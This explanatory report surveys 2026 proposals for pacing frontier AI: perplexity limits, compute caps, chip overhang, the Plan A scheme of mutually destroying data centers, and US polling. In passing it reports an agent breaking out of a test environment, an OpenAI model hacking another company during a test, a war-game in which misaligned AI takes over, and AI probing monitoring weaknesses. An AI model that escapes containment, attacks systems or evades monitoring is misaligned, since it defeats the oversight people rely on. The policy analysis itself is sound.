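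Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, and the values of −ln(p) add up to 12 for each. If one company splits the sentence into 10 tokens, its loss per token is 1.2, while a company that splits it into 15 gets 0.8. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Comparing loss per token would therefore make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit than they are. A company could also make its models look further from the limit by switching to longer tokens. Measuring the loss per character would solve this problem, but the companies would still have to agree on a secret test text that none of them had trained on.

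### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and offering to work with OpenAI on shared measures. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but gave three reasons not to rely on it as a limit: it misses gains from reinforcement learning, companies can shift it by changing how they train or test a model, and limiting it would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

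Good evidence supports the first reason. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss, but they score 130, 133 and 140 on AECI, an index of overall capability. OpenAI's models differ even more.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was 12 points more capable. Anthropic has an interest in this argument, since a careless comparison of losses would make its models look more advanced than OpenAI's. But the point holds within each company, where differences between tokenizers matter much less. Kaplan also warns that outsiders can compare only the slopes of the two companies' curves, not the losses themselves.

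Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how fast AI would still progress under a perplexity limit. Among openly available reasoning models whose pretrained versions have the same perplexity, capability rises 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If that also held for the leading companies, the limit could at most halve the speed of progress. It would probably slow progress less than that, because companies could move money and researchers from pretraining to post-training.

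The fixed compute ceiling in the opening example also cut growth by roughly half. However, a compute ceiling does not restrict any gains from better algorithms. A perplexity limit restricts gains from better pretraining, but not from improvements made after pretraining.

Kaplan would combine measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki had also written of "perplexity and other measurements", so they disagree mostly about how much weight perplexity should get. Several measures would be harder to manipulate than one, but the companies would have more to argue about before agreeing on a limit.

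Altman and Brockman gave Pachocki's idea OpenAI's official support on 30 November. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and as people became more capable, but a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. They said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

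They did not say where that limit should be. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that they also did not say who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh on the idea, but the proposal currently imposes no limits. OpenAI has at least shown that it can pause. Constantin refers to OpenAI's own account that it suspended work on its strongest models in September because an agent had broken out of a closed test environment.

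### What makes each limit move

| Proposal | What it measures | Likely way around it | What changes the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers-only stop | Share of compute serving customers | Preparing training data in advance | A government decision |
| Compute shares | Shares of compute by use | Labelling capability work as safety work | Regulators, guided by capability tests |
| Nine-month rule | Age of models that assist research | Disguising research as ordinary use | The date |
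| 60- to 90-day wait | Days before a stronger model assists research | Claiming that the model is only slightly better | The date, though an agency may lengthen the wait |
| Monthly risk limit | Assessors' estimates of catastrophe | Putting pressure on the assessors | Evidence of safety |
| OpenAI's evolving limits | Perplexity and other measurements | More reinforcement learning | Agreement between companies, then evidence of safety |

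Auditors could enforce the first four mainly from a company's records, although they would have to judge what counts as research. The last two require much harder judgements about how likely a catastrophe is or whether people understand a model.

The date-based rules are the easiest to apply, but they only delay a model's use. After nine months or 90 days, a company may use the model in its research whether or not anyone has learned to control it, unless the government intervenes under a separate power. Nardo's growth cap had the same problem. The compute shares do not depend on evidence of safety either, and because they limit only the speed of research, a company can eventually reach any level of capability under them.

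OpenAI's limits could in principle stop progress until the safeguards were in place, which makes them the closest of the six proposals to a capability ceiling that governments raise in steps. They also need the most agreement, because competing companies would have to settle on a measure, a first limit and the evidence needed to exceed it. A company that was behind would have a strong reason to ask for a limit just above its own best model. The companies may not have long to negotiate, because Pachocki thinks a wave of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027.

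## Whether a limit stores up a faster jump later

Any limit on training could end suddenly. A government might repeal it, a country might leave an agreement, or a developer might find a way around the rules. By then developers might own far more chips than the limit let them use for one model, and they would know better training methods than when it began. They could then train a much more capable model within months, instead of in smaller steps over several years. This possible jump is the overhang that critics of limits warn about. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* suggests measuring it by how many orders of magnitude of training compute the leading labs could quickly add.

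### How the gap widens

Suppose the world's stock of compute triples every year, slightly less than the 3.3-fold growth Emberson measured. After five years it is 243 times as large. Under a fixed ceiling, the largest permitted training run stays the same size, so the ratio of the stock to that run also grows 243-fold. Under a cap that lets training runs grow 58% a year, the largest permitted run grows about tenfold over the same period, and the ratio grows about 24-fold.

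A developer that still had the same share of the world's chips when the limit ended could increase its largest run by these factors. The table also includes a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms, as in the opening example, so effective compute would grow ninefold a year without a limit.

| Rule | Gain in effective compute over five years | Jump when the rule ends | Same jump at the unlimited pace |
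|---|---|---|---|
| Growth cap of 58% a year | × 2,400 | × 24 | 1.5 years |
| Fixed ceiling | × 243 | × 243 | 2.5 years |
| Ceiling cut to a third each year | none | × 59,000 | 5 years |

The developer ends up with about 59,000 times its original effective compute in all three cases, so the rule only determines how much of the increase is gradual and how much comes at once. The growth cap leaves the smallest jump because it has already let developers train larger models. That is an advantage for someone who mainly fears sudden change, but not for someone who thinks the next tenfold increase is itself too dangerous.

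The gap widens more slowly if chip production grows more slowly. In 2025, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the stock would grow 2.25-fold a year through 2027. At that rate, the gap would widen 58-fold in five years under the fixed ceiling and about sixfold under the growth cap.

A ceiling below the frontier, like the one Scher and colleagues propose, immediately creates a gap between the training compute developers are allowed to use and the amount they could use. The proposed agreement therefore relies heavily on its chip controls.

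More chips also let people run more copies of the models they already have. Figures for GPT-4 from a reader of AI Impacts imply that its training cluster could have run more than a thousand copies of it. If models stay the same size while the stock grows 243-fold, people can run 243 times as many copies without breaking a limit on training.

### Would developers catch up?

The table assumes that a developer can use all its extra chips as soon as the limit ends. AI Impacts treats this as one extreme, in which a lab returns to the level it would have reached without a pause. At the other extreme, progress resumes at its old rate, and a lab that stopped for two years stays two years behind. AI Impacts expects the outcome to fall somewhere in between but does not know where. This matters to a leading lab considering a pause on its own, because it would lose part of its lead if it couldn't make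 up the lost progress afterwards.

Whether a limit stores up a faster jump depends partly on whether a lab could go straight to a training run of 10^28 FLOP, and how much worse the result would be than if it had waited a few years. Such a run would use about 500 times GPT-4's training compute but only eight times Nesov's estimate for the largest models of 2026. AI Impacts thinks the run would go better if the lab had completed one of 10^27 FLOP a year earlier, but can't say how much better.

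Suppose a lab can increase its largest run at most tenfold at a time, and each attempt takes four months. If the limit is lifted after five years, the lab needs three attempts, or a year, to use its full share of the chips if it was under the fixed ceiling, and two attempts, or eight months, if it was under the growth cap. The need to learn in stages would spread out the jump, but a year is still a short time to absorb several years of progress.

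AI Impacts lists other reasons to expect only partial catch-up. A lab that has gone without better models has also missed the research help, talented staff, money and useful data they would have brought. Researchers restricted to small runs might also have missed improvements that work only at large scale, though they could find several in quick succession once they could train large models.

Lifland estimates that Anthropic would almost fully catch up after delaying a training run, but Anthropic can keep experimenting during the delay. A limit that held back all research compute for years would be different because, in the model by Whitfill and colleagues, it would also leave developers with worse algorithms.

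None of this matters if the limit lasts and nobody can evade it. AI Impacts therefore asks how the limit might end. It could expire on a set date or when some condition is met. A government could repeal it after a rival's breakthrough, or a court could strike it down. If the expiry date is known, as in Finke's five-year agreement, developers could buy chips in advance to use as soon as the limit ends.

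Even if AI progress caught up completely after a limit ended, the world would gain some time, but probably when it is less useful. AI Impacts compares two years of steady progress with two years of no progress followed by a sudden jump equal to two years of progress. Like the AI Futures Project, it thinks a month is worth more when models are close to being dangerous. A limit that ends in a jump adds time while models are weaker but leaves less of it when they are close to being dangerous.

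### Would developers still buy the chips?

The example also assumes that a limit on training doesn't affect chip sales, but developers buy many chips to train better models. AI Impacts notes that both AI progress and the promise of more attract investment. Some opponents of the overhang argument conclude that slowing the growth of models would also slow the growth of chip production.

In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and serving customers. If all new chips were split evenly this way and a limit ended all purchases for research, a stock of chips that would have tripled in a year would only double. After five years it would have grown 32-fold instead of 243-fold, and under the growth cap the gap would have widened only about threefold. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because a ceiling on training runs still allows experiments, so labs would keep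 buying some chips for research.

Demand for running existing models would also keep chip sales up. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, even AI frozen at its present level would transform the economy over 20 years about as much as the internet did. In the interview, Daniel Kokotajlo expected that a rule moving compute from research to customers would slightly lower the price of using AI, which should encourage people to use it more. But investors who had hoped for much better models might put in less money.

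Developers can use many of the same chips for running models and for training them. A large business in running models for customers would therefore leave a lot of hardware that could switch to training if the limit ended. Among other projects, 80,000 Hours recommends that hardware specialists develop kits that restrict a data center to running finished models. These kits would reduce this overhang only if owners could not quickly remove them.

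### How Plan A could make a collapse faster

Plan A calls for the compute stock to grow while governments hold back algorithms. In July 2026 Tom Davidson criticized this choice in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. He compared the plan to halting a fire outside a city and then filling the city with wooden structures for studying the fire. If the fire got in, it would spread much faster than it would have before.

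Davidson starts from the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If compute has grown by a factor of K, then

speed-up = 5^(log10 K)

In the scenario, compute grows about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033, so the speed-up by then is 5^2, or 25. Compute grows roughly another 100-fold by 2040, which makes K about 10,000 and the speed-up 5^4, or about 600. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

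By the same formula, the 243-fold larger chip stock in the opening example would make an intelligence explosion about 46 times as fast under either the growth cap or the fixed ceiling. The growth cap shrinks the jump in the size of the largest model, but the speed of an explosion depends on the total number of chips.

The figure of 600 depends heavily on the fivefold estimate. If ten times as much compute only doubled the speed, an explosion would be four times as fast in 2033 and 16 times as fast in 2040. A reader of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* also objected that some research takes time however many chips are available. More chips would not speed up an experiment that needs a week to show a result.

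If 5% of a year's work cannot be sped up, that part alone takes 18 days. An intelligence explosion would then take about a month in 2033 and 19 days in 2040, so all the chips added between those years would shorten it by less than two weeks. This would rule out superintelligence in a day, but a month is still very little time for governments to react.

Algorithms build up along with compute. A country that broke the agreement could almost immediately start using all the published algorithms that governments had banned as too dangerous. Meanwhile, more companies and countries would acquire enough chips for their own intelligence explosion. Davidson fears that each would be tempted to start first, because whoever did might have superintelligence within a week.

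A faster jump later matters more if the danger without Plan A is low. For someone who already puts the chance of extinction at 99%, a faster intelligence explosion can hardly make things worse. But if the chance is 10% because a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion driven by better software, the chips built under Plan A could make that explosion possible.

Another reader of Davidson's essay thought the chips were the main danger. In this reader's view, language models learn deep new skills too slowly to set off an explosion soon, but the language model business pays for an enormous supply of hardware, which someone with a better idea could use at any time. The reader would therefore limit the chips and the factories that make them.

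### Destroying each other's data centers

The AI Futures Project knew about the problem, partly because Davidson had raised it when commenting on a draft. It proposes that each side be able to destroy the chips the other has built since the agreement. If the agreement collapsed, both would return to roughly the compute they had at the start. The group calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

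The United States would build its new data centers in a country such as Mongolia, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada. Each side's chips would need regular coded messages from the other to keep working. Either side could stop sending the messages, or send troops to seize the other's data centers. Kokotajlo thinks either step would be much less likely to start a world war than a Chinese missile strike on data centers near Washington.

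The host countries would have to agree to the data centers. A critic quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* could not imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centers, especially if their country had been chosen as a soft target. Kokotajlo doesn't insist on Canada and expects some countries would want the money and influence.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had already proposed a related form of deterrence, called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which any state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Plan A adds an agreement and arranges in advance for both sides' hardware to be easy to destroy.

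Davidson has three doubts about whether this would work. The first is whether anyone would notice a violation in time. If detecting it took several days, the explosion might already be over, or the violator might have copied its best models and algorithms to a safe place. Expert-level AI systems could also search for weaknesses in the monitoring, so Davidson would train AI systems everywhere to refuse to help with this.

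Kokotajlo relies on Plan A's transparency rule, which would let rival companies and foreign governments watch continuously, whereas an auditor who visits monthly leaves a lab unobserved for weeks at a time. A reader studying the problem told Forethought that good enough verification would solve most of the difficulties Davidson raises. Such verification would make violations much easier to detect, but a government would still have to act on them.

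The second doubt is whether a country could destroy the chips quickly. The violator might have secretly disabled the shut-off mechanism, or be ready to fly in troops to defend its buildings. Davidson suggests keeping a country's armed forces away from its data centers and from the area around the country that hosts them. A third power complicates the arrangement. If some of Europe's data centers were within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, neither country could destroy all of them alone. China and Europe could then start an intelligence explosion together, and the United States could not stop it.

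Davidson worries most about whether a government would choose to destroy the other's chips after a violation. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects retaliation. Under Plan A, the fear of retaliation would discourage the country that is supposed to punish the violation. If the United States broke the agreement, China could destroy the American chips and lose its own in retaliation, or keep its chips and join the race.

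Both countries would lose far more than some data centers. Robots and factories could soon replace the destroyed chips, so China would have to destroy the US robots and factories too, and the United States would destroy China's in return. By then, robots and factories might make up most of both economies. Davidson notes that Nvidia has successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips, and expects much stronger pressure against destroying most of the physical economy.

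China would have a further reason to hold back. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20%. Both also keep some chips in storage where the other can't reach them, in proportion to what they owned before the deal, so the United States has 80% of the stored chips and China has 8%. If each country destroyed all the chips it could reach in the other, China would go from having over half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much. This makes an American threat to punish China more believable than a Chinese threat to punish the United States.

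Kokotajlo agrees that the costs would be huge, but considers this an advantage because governments should destroy each other's chips only to prevent something they fear even more, not over a tariff. For lesser dangers they would use ordinary diplomatic pressure. His example is a Chinese company that develops a technique that lets AI systems keep learning on the job but breaks many existing safety methods. The United States might object strongly but be unwilling to destroy the chips over it.

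A country could therefore advance in steps, none alarming enough to justify such a drastic response. A critic of the AI Futures Project also complained that the deal lacked decision procedures. This gap is serious because the plan might give governments only days to decide.

Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo, asked what would happen if neither side was willing to wreck its economy. Kokotajlo imagined a new American president who favors AI, and companies that believe they have found a safe path to superintelligence. Other countries are unconvinced but not frightened enough to act, so the United States goes ahead. He still prefers this to today's race, because people would have had several years to study the problem and criticize the companies' safety arguments. His reply holds only if governments judge the danger correctly, and he calls regulators' mistakes the group's "number one concern".

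To overcome hesitation, Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy.

Davidson thinks that if nobody destroyed the chips, China would be much better placed to win than it is today. It would have almost caught up in compute, and the published algorithms would have removed most of America's remaining advantage. He fears this could end in a single global dictatorship, though he thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover much more than it increases the risk of dictatorship.

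### Speed and safety knowledge

A faster explosion may not be more dangerous. One reviewer of Plan A replied to Davidson that the risk depends on how much people know about alignment when the explosion begins. If they learn something every year, an explosion after a collapse in 2033 could be safer than one in 2030, even if it were faster. The reviewer also pointed out that people and AI systems would have some influence over the explosion's speed, so it would not automatically reach the maximum.

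This is a good reply for problems that researchers can solve in advance. Other problems may appear only in the more capable systems built during the explosion, and solving those takes time. With only a month, researchers would have little chance to stop, find out why a model was behaving badly and retrain it.

The AI Futures Project has seen both factors in its exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. About ten of these began with an informal agreement on something like Plan A. In one, governments severely restricted compute but did not require companies to publish their research. After several years the players had learned little about alignment. A new administration then removed the limits, and misaligned AI took over. Kokotajlo recalls similar outcomes roughly twice. An exercise is weak evidence about real governments, but this one shows how a limit can leave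 developers with plenty of chips and little new knowledge.

### Fewer chips, better algorithms

Davidson's alternative is to ban new chips and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through software. If the agreement collapsed, developers would have to build more hardware before they could go much faster. Kokotajlo called the proposal "a very reasonable alternative plan" and said he would be very happy with it.

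He still preferred Plan A, partly because nobody can withdraw an algorithm. He also suspects that completely new kinds of AI are more likely to go wrong than larger versions of familiar ones. Future models may, for example, reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that people can't read, because it is more efficient than reasoning in words. A safe method might need ten times as much compute as an unsafe one. Under Plan A, the growing supply of chips would provide the extra compute in a year or two, whereas with a fixed supply the safe method would slow everything down tenfold.

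Davidson accepts that progress through compute is probably safer while an agreement lasts. But researchers will have to learn to control neuralese eventually, and they could do it with help from today's more readable systems. He would start with software because governments could add chips later if that proved safer. If governments started with chips and found they couldn't reliably destroy them, they would have to persuade people to give up hugely valuable data centers.

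Both men worry about steps that are hard to reverse. In the first weeks after a limit collapses, a large stock of chips looks more dangerous than better algorithms, since developers could use the chips at once. Over decades the algorithms may matter more, because chips wear out. Davidson's argument for starting with software also assumes that early software advances don't produce an AI that governments would want to withdraw.

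A staff member of Lightcone, the organization that runs LessWrong, suggested a similar "Plan A*" in reply to the AI Futures Project. Under this plan, governments would severely restrict the compute supply and expect algorithms to keep improving, but much more slowly. The staff member, who had worked on AI 2040 for months, thought this could gain 15 to 30 years by itself in many cases.

Whether a limit stores up a faster jump later depends on how much algorithmic progress needs new hardware. Whitfill and colleagues' model supports the idea that progress does need it, but the model assumes that software alone cannot drive an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers such an explosion, in which AI systems become dramatically more capable by finding improvements that work on existing chips. If that can happen, a ban on new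 chips would stop a future explosion from getting faster but would not prevent one.

Davidson suggests keeping the better algorithms from covert projects by tightening security and favoring algorithms that work well only at large scale. Developers could also design their software to fit the chips in official data centers, so that it runs badly elsewhere. Kokotajlo points out that people's fears about covert projects should be consistent with their view of the open ones. Anyone who thinks a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years should expect the largest labs, with far more chips, to get there in months.

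### Dismantling the chip industry

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed going further by removing the means of making advanced chips. The United States, its allies and China would destroy many existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines that print their circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. They would also break up the teams that know how to build those machines. The reader estimated that rebuilding all this and training frontier models again would take 10 to 20 years, time governments could use to revive the agreement.

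This would shrink the overhang instead of just stopping its growth. If most of the chips that governments spared also wore out within a few years, developers would have little hardware left to run better algorithms on.

The obvious objection to dismantling is the cost. The reader expected it to cause a huge stock market crash, but thought the losses might be no more than twice as large as under Plan A, where investors would also lose the rapid growth they expected. Others in the discussion replied that delaying enormous economic growth for a century is far worse than delaying it for ten years. The reader conceded this, but still guessed that the announcement of Plan A alone would cause a crash 30% to 50% as big as the one from dismantling. Although markets have never faced anything comparable, this guess suggests that dismantling might be more feasible than it first appears for a government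 strong enough to impose Plan A.

### Raising the limit gradually

The least drastic way to avoid a jump is to keep the limit from ending all at once. AI Impacts recommends that anyone designing a ceiling plan what comes after it. Governments could raise the ceiling gradually or replace it with safety audits of large training runs.

In the comments on *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, one reader favored letting training compute grow more slowly than in 2023 but fast enough to close the gap over time. The reader thought it was natural for training compute to grow somewhat faster than computing in general, because AI was moving from a tiny share of the world's computation to a much larger one. Another reader preferred to accept an overhang and stop people from exploiting it, since that might be easier than solving alignment in a hurry.

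The middle path is harder now that the stock of AI chips grows so quickly. Suppose governments want to close a 243-fold gap over ten years. If the stock keeps tripling each year, the permitted run has to grow by

3 × 243^(1/10) ≈ 5.2

times a year. That is slightly faster than frontier training compute grows today without any limit. If the stock grew by only 58% a year, the permitted run would have to grow 2.7-fold, and if it stopped growing, 1.7-fold.

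Governments that want to lift a limit on training slowly therefore also need to limit chips. Under Nardo's growth cap, the gap would not widen if governments applied the same 58% to the world's compute stock, but chip production would then have to grow far more slowly than it does now.

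## Whether slower growth keeps more support than a hard stop

Every delay calculated so far assumes that the limit stays in force, but governments, companies and voters will tolerate only so much restriction. The political argument for a growth cap is that it uses up less of this tolerance per year of delay than a hard stop does.

That standard is hard to meet, because a gradual limit also delays less. In the opening example, a growth cap of 58% a year delays effective compute by about 1.9 years over five years. A fixed ceiling delays it by about 2.8 years over the same period, and a ceiling that falls as fast as algorithms improve delays it by the full five. The growth cap therefore gains more delay for the same loss of goodwill only if it loses less than about two-thirds as much goodwill a year as the fixed ceiling, and less than about 37% as much as the falling one.

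This assumes that support declines steadily. There may instead be a threshold, so that a rule lasts indefinitely if its burden stays below that level and collapses quickly if it doesn't. A growth cap that stayed below the threshold would then have a big advantage, but it would have to last eight years to gain as much time as a three-year halt, leaving aside any catching up afterwards.

The limit that is easiest to adopt may not be the easiest to keep. A government can adopt a limit with enough support at one moment, perhaps just after an accident, but keeping it requires support after the alarm has faded and companies have had years to lobby. A halt might pass in a crisis and lose its majority a year later, while a mild rule might never seem urgent enough to pass but cause little trouble once in place.

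Even a mild rule can be short-lived. President Biden's reporting rules lasted only 15 months, though probably more because they were set by executive order than because of the burden they imposed.

The AI Futures Project expects domestic limits to be fairly short-lived in any case, because the United States can slow down alone for only about a year before China catches up. The main difficulty at home is therefore getting a limit adopted. Whether the limit lasts matters much more for an international agreement, which could gain years or decades.

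### The case for going gradually

A gradual limit preserves most of what people like about AI, because customers still get better models and companies still have something new to sell. A halt would still let companies earn revenue from their existing models, but it would end the growth their investors are counting on.

Starting early with a moderate limit also gives institutions practice. The AI Futures Project argues that officials who have enforced a moderate limit will be more competent at enforcing a strict one, and that the first limit sets a precedent for the next. Its members all want the government to try moderate measures now. They warn that a government that waits for AI to automate software engineering may never act, because it might change its mind or because AI might pass even more dangerous milestones before everyone agrees that the first one has arrived.

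Gradual limits can also attract people who reject a pause. Amodei, who called a halt infeasible and undesirable, proposed a waiting period. Dean Ball, who signed the July letter on pacing, wrote that he and most of the signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate". Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Ball and others with similar views.

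These supporters accept pacing because they expect AI progress to be so fast without it that waiting a few weeks would be a small sacrifice. Samuel Hammond thinks that once AI systems do all AI research, a leap like the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 could happen at least once a day. He wants companies to coordinate delays between such leaps through an industry body with a narrow antitrust exemption.

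People who support Ball's slowdown could easily oppose a stricter limit such as Nardo's target. Ball's slowdown would leave progress faster than it is now, whereas Nardo's target would cut the growth of training compute to well below its present rate.

### The case for a plain stop

Voters can understand a ban on training new frontier models without learning what a FLOP is. A ban also leaves inspectors fewer judgements to make than a rule about shares of research compute, which requires them to decide what counts as research. Between countries, however, a ban would use up goodwill very quickly if each had to shut down most of its AI chips for a time. The AI Futures Project warns that this might be necessary if governments had not prepared ways to verify a stop.

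A limit that rises over time invites bargaining over every increase. France and Germany lobbied to raise the European Union's compute threshold even though crossing it only brings extra obligations. Companies with billions of dollars' worth of idle chips would lobby much harder. Under a hard stop, the limit stays where it is until somebody makes a convincing case for starting again.

A full stop has this advantage more than a ceiling in FLOP does, because the ceiling has to be lowered as algorithms improve, and companies can fight each cut. A growth cap with a schedule set in advance, like Nardo's, might cause fewer arguments.

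The most serious objection to starting gently, which MIRI also advises against, is that early limits may use up support before the danger is greatest. A constant cap on research compute delays progress mostly while models are still fairly weak. If companies and voters are tired of restrictions by the time AI can automate research, governments will find it harder to tighten them. If nothing goes wrong, people may also decide that a rule was unnecessary, even if it prevented harm.

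An early limit could plausibly set a precedent that makes the next one feel normal, or it could exhaust people's patience. Which happens probably depends on whether the early years bring visible accidents, which the limit's designers can't control.

Some people want an immediate stop. In the summer of 2026, after an OpenAI model had hacked another company during a test, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued that nobody at a frontier lab should be working on capabilities. He thought the danger was so great that it made sense for a lab to stop even if others did not, and that each lab that stopped would make it easier for others to follow. Mowshowitz did not yet agree, but he was much less sure of his position than he had been two weeks earlier.

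Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to demand a pause, quoting each company's promise to stop under certain conditions. OpenAI had promised in 2025 to halt development if its models reached a "critical" level of capability without strong safeguards. Outsiders can hold a company to a plain promise like this. But OpenAI had just invoked that threshold for its Astra model. According to Mowshowitz, it locked the model down and took extra precautions, but Altman still planned to release it soon. People could still argue about which safeguards were strong enough, so even this stop was open to bargaining.

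### What Americans told pollsters

Several polls asked only about speed, including those in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and an Associated Press report by Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) asked about both speed and stopping, as did *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter.

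| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | Americans, 2025 | Create AI slowly and get it right the first time, or quickly at the price of mistakes? | 77% slowly, 23% quickly |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 adults, September–October 2025 | Support for "slow, heavily regulated" development | 73% |
| Future of Life Institute | Same | Support for an "immediate pause" until advanced AI is proven safe | 64% |
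| Pew Research Center | Adults, February 2026 | How fast is AI advancing? | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, June 2026 | Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation? | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute | Same | Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory guardrails? | 21% ban, 66% guardrails |
| Ortutay and Sanders | Adults, September 2026 | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

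Pew and the Associated Press got almost the same answer seven months apart, even though news of the OpenAI hack broke in between. So opinion about the pace looks fairly steady, but people were judging a technology that nobody had yet restricted.

In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 73% of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported a pause. The nine-point gap may not reflect a preference for slowing down over pausing, because respondents rated each approach separately and could support both. At least 37% must have done so, since the two figures add up to 137%. Some people who supported the slower approach may also have cared only about the regulation.

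Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that in the same survey, 30% thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, while 34% would allow it once it was confirmed that people could control it and make it safe. A halt with stated conditions for ending it could therefore have about twice as much support as a permanent one.

The AI Policy Institute came closest to asking people to choose between slower growth and a hard stop. The ban it asked about would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than existing ones, until research had proved that the new systems would be safe. Support for the ban fell by 42 points when the alternative changed from no regulation to guardrails, meaning compulsory safety measures and security standards for the most advanced models. It fell in both parties, and even among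 Democrats, who liked the ban most, only 26% preferred it to guardrails.

This is good evidence that a temporary ban gets less support than milder guardrails, but guardrails are not a growth cap. A company could meet them while doubling its training compute every few months. A growth cap might get nearly as much support as guardrails, or it might get as little as the ban because it would also deny people better models.

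Wording also matters a great deal. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. At least 48% of respondents must therefore have agreed with that and also preferred guardrails to the ban. The two answers are compatible because the ban would have stopped AI at its present level, while the other rule would stop it only at a higher one. Voters may accept a strict limit more readily if they think AI will not reach it soon. However, the survey presented the statement that 82% agreed with without a counterargument, which usually makes agreement look stronger than it is.

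In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* summarized its own poll as showing that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, which fits the argument for gradual limits. A month later, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. That seems closer to support for a stop, at least for the most powerful systems.

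None of these polls compares a growth cap with a fixed ceiling. They also can't show which would keep its support longer, because no government has yet imposed either. A pollster could get part of the answer by describing a growth cap to half of a sample and a fixed ceiling to the other half, giving both the same purpose and costs. The pollster would learn more by asking again after a year of bad news about jobs or China.

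### How strongly people feel

Voters can dislike the pace of AI development without making it a priority. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which half said AI was moving too fast, but AI came last on a list of 13 issues they cared about. The organisation that commissioned the poll was launched by Alex Bores, a politician and prominent target of the AI industry, so the low ranking was probably not the result it wanted.

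This threatens any limit, because the companies will stay focused on the issue after voters lose interest. A gradual limit may be more vulnerable, because regulators could loosen a growth cap through small technical changes that few voters would notice, while the end of a halt would be front-page news. On the other hand, 74% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents expected AI to become a more important political issue.

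People who work in AI or use it every day also have different views from everyone else. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full report on the Future of Life Institute's survey, shows that 52% of people who work in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development. An immediate pause was among the three most popular approaches for women, people without a college degree and people who had never used AI tools, but not for people who used them every day. If using AI makes people less willing to pause it, support for a halt could shrink as more people come to depend on it. The survey can't show whether it does, since people who already liked AI may have been more likely to use it.

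### Reactions to the 2026 proposals

The proposals of late 2026 were mild compared with a treaty to stop AI, but they still met strong opposition. Ortutay and Sanders reported that President Trump resisted slowing down because he feared China would gain an advantage. Their poll did not clearly show public support for his position. In it, 67% disapproved of how he was handling AI, and slightly less than half thought it highly important for the government to focus on competing with China, compared with about 80% for keeping AI under human control.

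Amodei's moderation did not win over David Sacks, an adviser to Trump. According to *AI leaders beg*, an Axios report from December 2026, Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry has shaped the rules to suit itself.

Critics who want stricter regulation made a similar charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere and that his ideas sound appealing in the abstract. But Karpf thinks that all of these ideas benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that the company would revise them if they got in its way.

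Karpf is particularly doubtful about placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who earns a fifth of that will eventually apply for a job there, and one who earns as much will probably be paid by people invested in the company. Amodei had pointed to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks have them only because the government requires it. Karpf thinks a closer comparison is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which failed to restrain its client Enron.

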